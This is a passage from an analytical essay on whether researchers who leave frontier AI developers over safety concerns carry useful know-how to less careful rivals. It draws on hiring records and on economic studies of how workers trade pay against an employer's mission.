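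The destinations of the 41 moves counted changed quickly. At least 22 of the 27 moves in 2025 went to Meta, most of them during the hiring campaign that summer. In the first eight months of 2026, 11 of 14 went to OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether an ordinary departure helps a less careful developer therefore depends heavily on which companies are spending money on hiring that year. A researcher who might have quit OpenAI over safety in June 2025 faced a much higher p₀ by staying than one who might have quit a year later.

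Ordinary moves also affect r, the share of a recruit's contribution that the developer would have gained anyway. Even the shortest of these lists has more than three times as many moves as the table of safety leavers has people, and it covers a shorter period. A less careful developer that wants to know how a rival trains its models therefore has many chances to hire someone who knows. Published papers are becoming a less reliable source of this knowledge, however. Nolan notes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and as more developers do the same, what recruits know should become more valuable.

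### People the record misses

Most people who leave over safety probably never say so. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his. Only three of the roughly 14 who left appear in the table above.

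Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a financial reason to stay silent, because their exit agreements threatened them with the loss of their vested equity if they criticized the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the terms, but people who hope to keep working in a small industry still have reason to leave without criticizing their employer.

Goldman named eight of the people who left more quietly, and at least four of them, Schulman, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jonathan Uesato, went on to work at Anthropic. Their moves are stronger evidence for the counter-claim because they had not protested publicly and so had no public stance to stay consistent with. But the evidence comes from one team at one company, at a time when Anthropic was recruiting that team's members.

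Elsewhere, even the basic facts about quiet departures are hard to interpret. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026 with a post thanking Elon Musk. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Musk implied he had pushed out Ba and another co-founder. Ba may or may not have had safety concerns. His reasons hardly matter for the know-how argument, because xAI has one of the lowest grades and almost any developer he joined would have a higher one. The quiet departures that could matter are those from the highest-graded companies. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported one example in July, the departure of an OpenAI safety and policy executive.

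People who leave a developer may also move again after their first new job. Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic before he joined Thinking Machines. Luke Metz and two other members of that company's founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), and by August Metz had moved to Meta. A study that recorded only his January move would miss his later move to a developer with a much lower grade. Neither man is known to have left over safety, but people who did can move again just as easily.

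Non-profit posts can also be temporary. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, before he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Four of the seven people in the table left in August 2026 or later, so most of their careers after leaving are still to come. But the later any of them joins a rival, the less useful their know-how will be to it.

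The reasons people give are often mixed. Kokotajlo's worries about safety were connected to a struggle over who controlled OpenAI. He had considered leaving before the board fired Altman in November 2023, and the removal of three safety-minded directors after Altman's return "sort of sealed the deal". Zarkesh said a loss of confidence in Anthropic was only part of the explanation, and a stricter rule might exclude that case. People may also emphasize safety because it sounds better than a quarrel with a manager, or leave it out because it sounds like an accusation. These errors could cancel out in a large sample, but with only seven people, each error matters.

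The most serious weakness in the argument may be that the people who speak out are generally not the ones with the most valuable know-how. Five of the seven worked on safety, and only Coxon is known to have trained frontier models. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). By contrast, in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Nobody reported safety as the reason for either move.

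If the most skilled researchers are also the least likely to resign in protest, the formula should use a lower k for people who leave over safety than for ordinary recruits, and there is less reason to worry that their resignations speed up less careful developers. Some exceptions could leave quietly, accept a large offer and never appear on a list like this one. But a less careful developer that wanted what Coxon knows about pretraining could instead make an offer to one of his former teammates who had no objection to the race.

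## Experiments and surveys on choosing an employer by conscience

The four known destinations of people who resigned over safety are too few to establish whether such people will turn down an offer from a less careful developer. Studies of ordinary workers cover far more people and measure how much pay someone will give up to work for an employer they approve of.

### Why values affect pay

Economists use the term "sorting" for the process by which people with different values end up at different employers. Besley and Ghatak (2005) modeled it in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. In their model, a worker's effort is the probability that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Workers who share the employer's mission also value success for its own sake, and their effort equals the bonus plus that personal value.

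Besley and Ghatak showed that mismatches between workers and employers' missions do not last, because some worker and some employer could always both gain by pairing up. Suppose ordinary companies compete for workers by paying a bonus of 0.8, which produces an effort of 0.8. Someone who places a personal value of 0.3 on an employer's mission will make the same effort there for a bonus of 0.5. The employer pays less, and the worker is no worse off. An employer whose mission means less to that worker would have to pay more for the same effort.

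In AI, this means a careful developer should be able to hire a safety-minded researcher for less than a careless developer could, which is the economic version of the counter-claim. Real workers sort less neatly than those in the model, which assumes that everyone knows each employer's mission and can move freely. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found from Swedish records that workers differ widely in which firms they prefer, and that sorting is "meaningful but imperfect".

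Sorting also depends on whether workers trust the employer to keep its mission. Besley and Ghatak noted that an employer that might later abandon its mission will struggle to recruit people who care about it, and that a board of trustees can help. Anthropic has a similar body, a trust whose members have no financial stake and can dismiss directors who fail to uphold the company's mission. But Anthropic has also weakened its pledge to pause, which could put such recruits off.

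### Short jobs

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as an employer on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 434 American workers in the experiment, 342 read a message about the employer's gifts to charity and 92 did not. All of them then stated the lowest pay, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for one minute of interpreting images. Burbano set the pay at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount. This gave workers a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more could lose them the task but could not raise their pay.

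Those who read about the gifts asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The 11% difference was only marginally significant and came mostly from the best workers. Without a message, people with perfect approval ratings wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, but the messages removed about 6 cents of that premium.

The second experiment took place on Elance, a site for freelancers, where a real start-up wanted someone to enter data. Seventy-nine people bid for the work. Those who had read a message saying that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $130.59. A few very high bids explain part of this gap, which fell to about $30 when Burbano left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders. The message also mentioned excellent customer service,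 so social responsibility may not account for all of the effect.

The workers' motives may have had little to do with conscience. In the first experiment, workers who took the gifts as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less pay, but feeling good about working for the employer had no clear link to pay. An AI researcher could also reason that a company that keeps its promises about safety will keep its promises to staff. The researcher would still take know-how to a careful developer, but only as long as they expected better treatment there.

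For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They sent letters to 1,103 people who had replied, offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the letters included four extra sentences saying that some of the company's clients were charities, which it charged only what the work cost.

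| Hourly pay | Applied after the plain letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overall, the four sentences raised applications by about 24%, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32%. The company then hired 170 randomly chosen applicants to record details from street photographs for up to ten days. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that people recruited with the charity letter took about 15% less time per photograph than the others. Combining higher pay with the charity letter attracted faster workers than one would expect from adding their separate effects, so an employer with an attractive mission may still have good reason to pay well.

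On alternate days, all the workers saw a notice that the day's client was a non-profit helping disadvantaged children get an education. They then spent 24% less time on each photograph and 42% less time idle between photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. If AI researchers respond in the same way, someone who joins a less careful developer despite misgivings will contribute less than they would at a company they believed in, and their know-how will do less to help the new employer catch up.

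Both studies randomized what people read, so they provide convincing evidence of cause and effect. But the jobs lasted minutes or days, and nobody had to turn down an employer they considered dangerous.

### Careers

Wage records cover job decisions that people live with for years. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used Swedish private-sector records from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, then compared pay in the fifth rated most sustainable with pay in the rest. Their main comparisons were between men in the same occupation and year. They focused on men because the Swedish military had tested men's cognitive and personal skills at enlistment, so they could adjust for the scores.

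| Comparison | How much lower pay was |
|---|---|
| All workers | About 8% |
| Jobs that exist in nearly every industry | About 13% |
| People who worked in both kinds of industry | About 5% |
| The firm with the best environmental rating in its industry, against its competitors | About 4% |

A researcher choosing between AI developers most resembles the people in the last two rows, where the gaps are smallest. Among people who only ever worked in one kind of industry, the gap was about 10%, twice the gap among those who moved. Plausibly, people with the strongest preferences rarely take a job they would later want to leave. Someone who resigned from a frontier developer over safety did take such a job, although they may have cared less about safety or had a higher opinion of the company when they joined.

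Krueger and colleagues checked the most obvious other explanations for the pay gap. Workers in the sustainable industries did not have shorter hours, and their pay did not catch up even after more than ten years with the same employer. Firms also paid more in years when damaging news came out about their environmental, social or governance record. Unmeasured differences between industries could still account for some of the gap, and workers who care about the environment may differ from those who care about AI risk.

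Workers in the sustainable industries were also better qualified, with 38% holding a university degree against 12% elsewhere. Together with the results for Burbano's top-rated workers and the faster recruits at the data-entry company, this suggests that responsible employers particularly attract able people. If that is true in AI, the researchers with the most know-how may care more about safety than the list of public resignations implies. But able people also get more job offers and are freer to choose among them.

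The counter-claim also depends on people avoiding employers they disapprove of, which is different from being drawn to good ones. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, had people rate the immorality of Swiss industries, including tobacco, weapons and lending. Pay was 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on the choice of industries and raters.

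Researchers created small labor markets in a laboratory to test whether immorality itself raised pay. Over 15 rounds, participants competed for jobs advising a client who had to choose one of ten options. Some markets offered only honest work. In the others, the adviser had to recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. The dishonest job continued to pay more even as participants gained experience, and those who had been more willing to lie in an earlier game were more likely to get it. So at least in a laboratory, some people keep refusing work they object to even when it is offered repeatedly.

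A second experiment fixed the number of jobs, so refusing one prevented no harm, and let workers who took the harmful job give up some of their own money to reduce the damage. People with stronger moral concerns were still reluctant to take that job. This is a problem for Shlegeris's idea that ten worried employees could make a careless developer safer, because the people best suited to that role may refuse it even when accepting would do good. But the people who took the harmful job reduced the damage more often than people in a beneficial job increased the benefit. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this and were unsure why.

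### What AI staff have said and done

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is the usual example of a safety reputation helping an AI company to recruit. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, pointed out that Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one. He was therefore probably choosing between employers rather than between kinds of work. Lazzaro concluded that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become more important in recruitment, which is a reasonable guess but rests largely on one person with unusually strong views.

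*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. In one count of 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's large share fits the theory that worried people choose to work at the company with the best safety ratings. But employees could also have become worried after joining, and signing was presumably easier at a company whose chief executive had also signed.

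Signing a statement is also much easier than refusing a job. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta recruited from OpenAI, signed the statement. A researcher can evidently want the whole industry to slow down and still work for a developer with a lower safety grade. It would be more informative to ask laboratory staff which developers they would refuse to join, and how much extra pay would change their minds.

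### Whether equal pay means that staff do not care

One forum user argued from pay that most of Anthropic's employees care relatively little about safety. The user reasoned that people who cared would accept less to work there, but Anthropic and OpenAI pay about the same. Anthropic might also have to pay extra because it recruits from a smaller pool of safety-minded candidates, but the user found it suspicious that this would exactly cancel the discount. Someone else replied that hiring only believers need not cost more, since SpaceX's staff put up with poor working conditions because they believe in its mission.

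The inference fails even if the companies pay the same. Suppose ten equally good researchers could each earn $1 million at OpenAI. Six would join Anthropic for $800,000, and the other four do not care which company they work for. If Anthropic wants eight of the ten and pays everyone on the same scale, it has to offer about $1 million. Pay is then equal, although six of the eight people it hires would have accepted 20% less. A company with a single pay scale has to offer everyone enough to attract the last person it needs, and one growing as fast as Anthropic soon runs out of candidates who would come for less.

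Besley and Ghatak's model provides another reason. Its two employers have different missions, and every worker joins the one whose mission they share. Both employers pay the same bonus, even though neither group would be as happy at the other company. The discount appears only in comparison with an employer that has no mission. OpenAI also has employees who believe in its mission, and some of them may think that releasing powerful AI quickly and widely does the most good.

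A comparison with Meta might therefore be more revealing. Its enormous offers in 2025 would fit a company that has to compensate recruits for a less attractive mission, but Meta was also behind its competitors, which might have forced it to pay more whatever its mission.

If pay is similar, where people go should reflect their preferences. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

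These figures are better evidence of some special appeal at Anthropic than equal pay is, although safety was only one possible source of that appeal. A fast-growing company has more vacancies, and its shares may be worth far more in a few years, so the jobs may not really have paid the same. An employer can also lose its appeal for reasons largely unrelated to risk, such as the changing identity that DeepMind staff described to Fortune (2026).

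The forum user also predicted that many employees would threaten to leave if Anthropic's leaders knowingly made its shares much less valuable by putting safety before growth. That would be a better test than comparing salaries, because employees' principles would cost them their own money. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next frontier model may turn out to be a mild version of this test.

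### When the next offer comes

The subjects of these studies were mostly ordinary workers, and none of the studies singled out people who had already given up a job on principle. Those who resign over safety are a much more selected group. Schneider and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In it, a person accepts a job if

pay − effort − (aversion to immoral work × perceived immorality of the job) ≥ value of the best alternative.

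Suppose a researcher gives up $2 million a year for a non-profit post worth $300,000 a year to them, and both jobs take the same effort. By this rule, their objection to the old company must outweigh $1.7 million a year. If they object twice as strongly to a less careful developer, it would have to offer more than $3.7 million a year to recruit them. By contrast, someone who would accept 5% less from an employer they approve of, like the Swedes who worked in both kinds of industry, would switch for an offer about 5% higher.

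People who resign over safety should therefore be much harder to recruit than the averages suggest, but AI companies can also offer far more than the employers in these studies. The largest effect of any employer's message was the 44% reduction on Elance, and a rival could overcome even that preference by paying 79% more. Lazzaro put the top packages for experienced researchers at $10 million in 2024, and some have since been far larger. Few of the people known to have resigned over safety were likely to get offers that large, but a less careful developer could afford $3.7 million for someone whose know-how it badly wanted.

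Under the rule, enough money would overcome any objection, but some people may refuse at any salary. For the rest, the amount needed to recruit them can fall after they resign. If the non-profit in the example lost its funding and the researcher had no other income, the less careful developer would need to offer only $3.4 million. It might need to offer much less if it persuaded the researcher that it had become more careful, or that they could make it safer from the inside.
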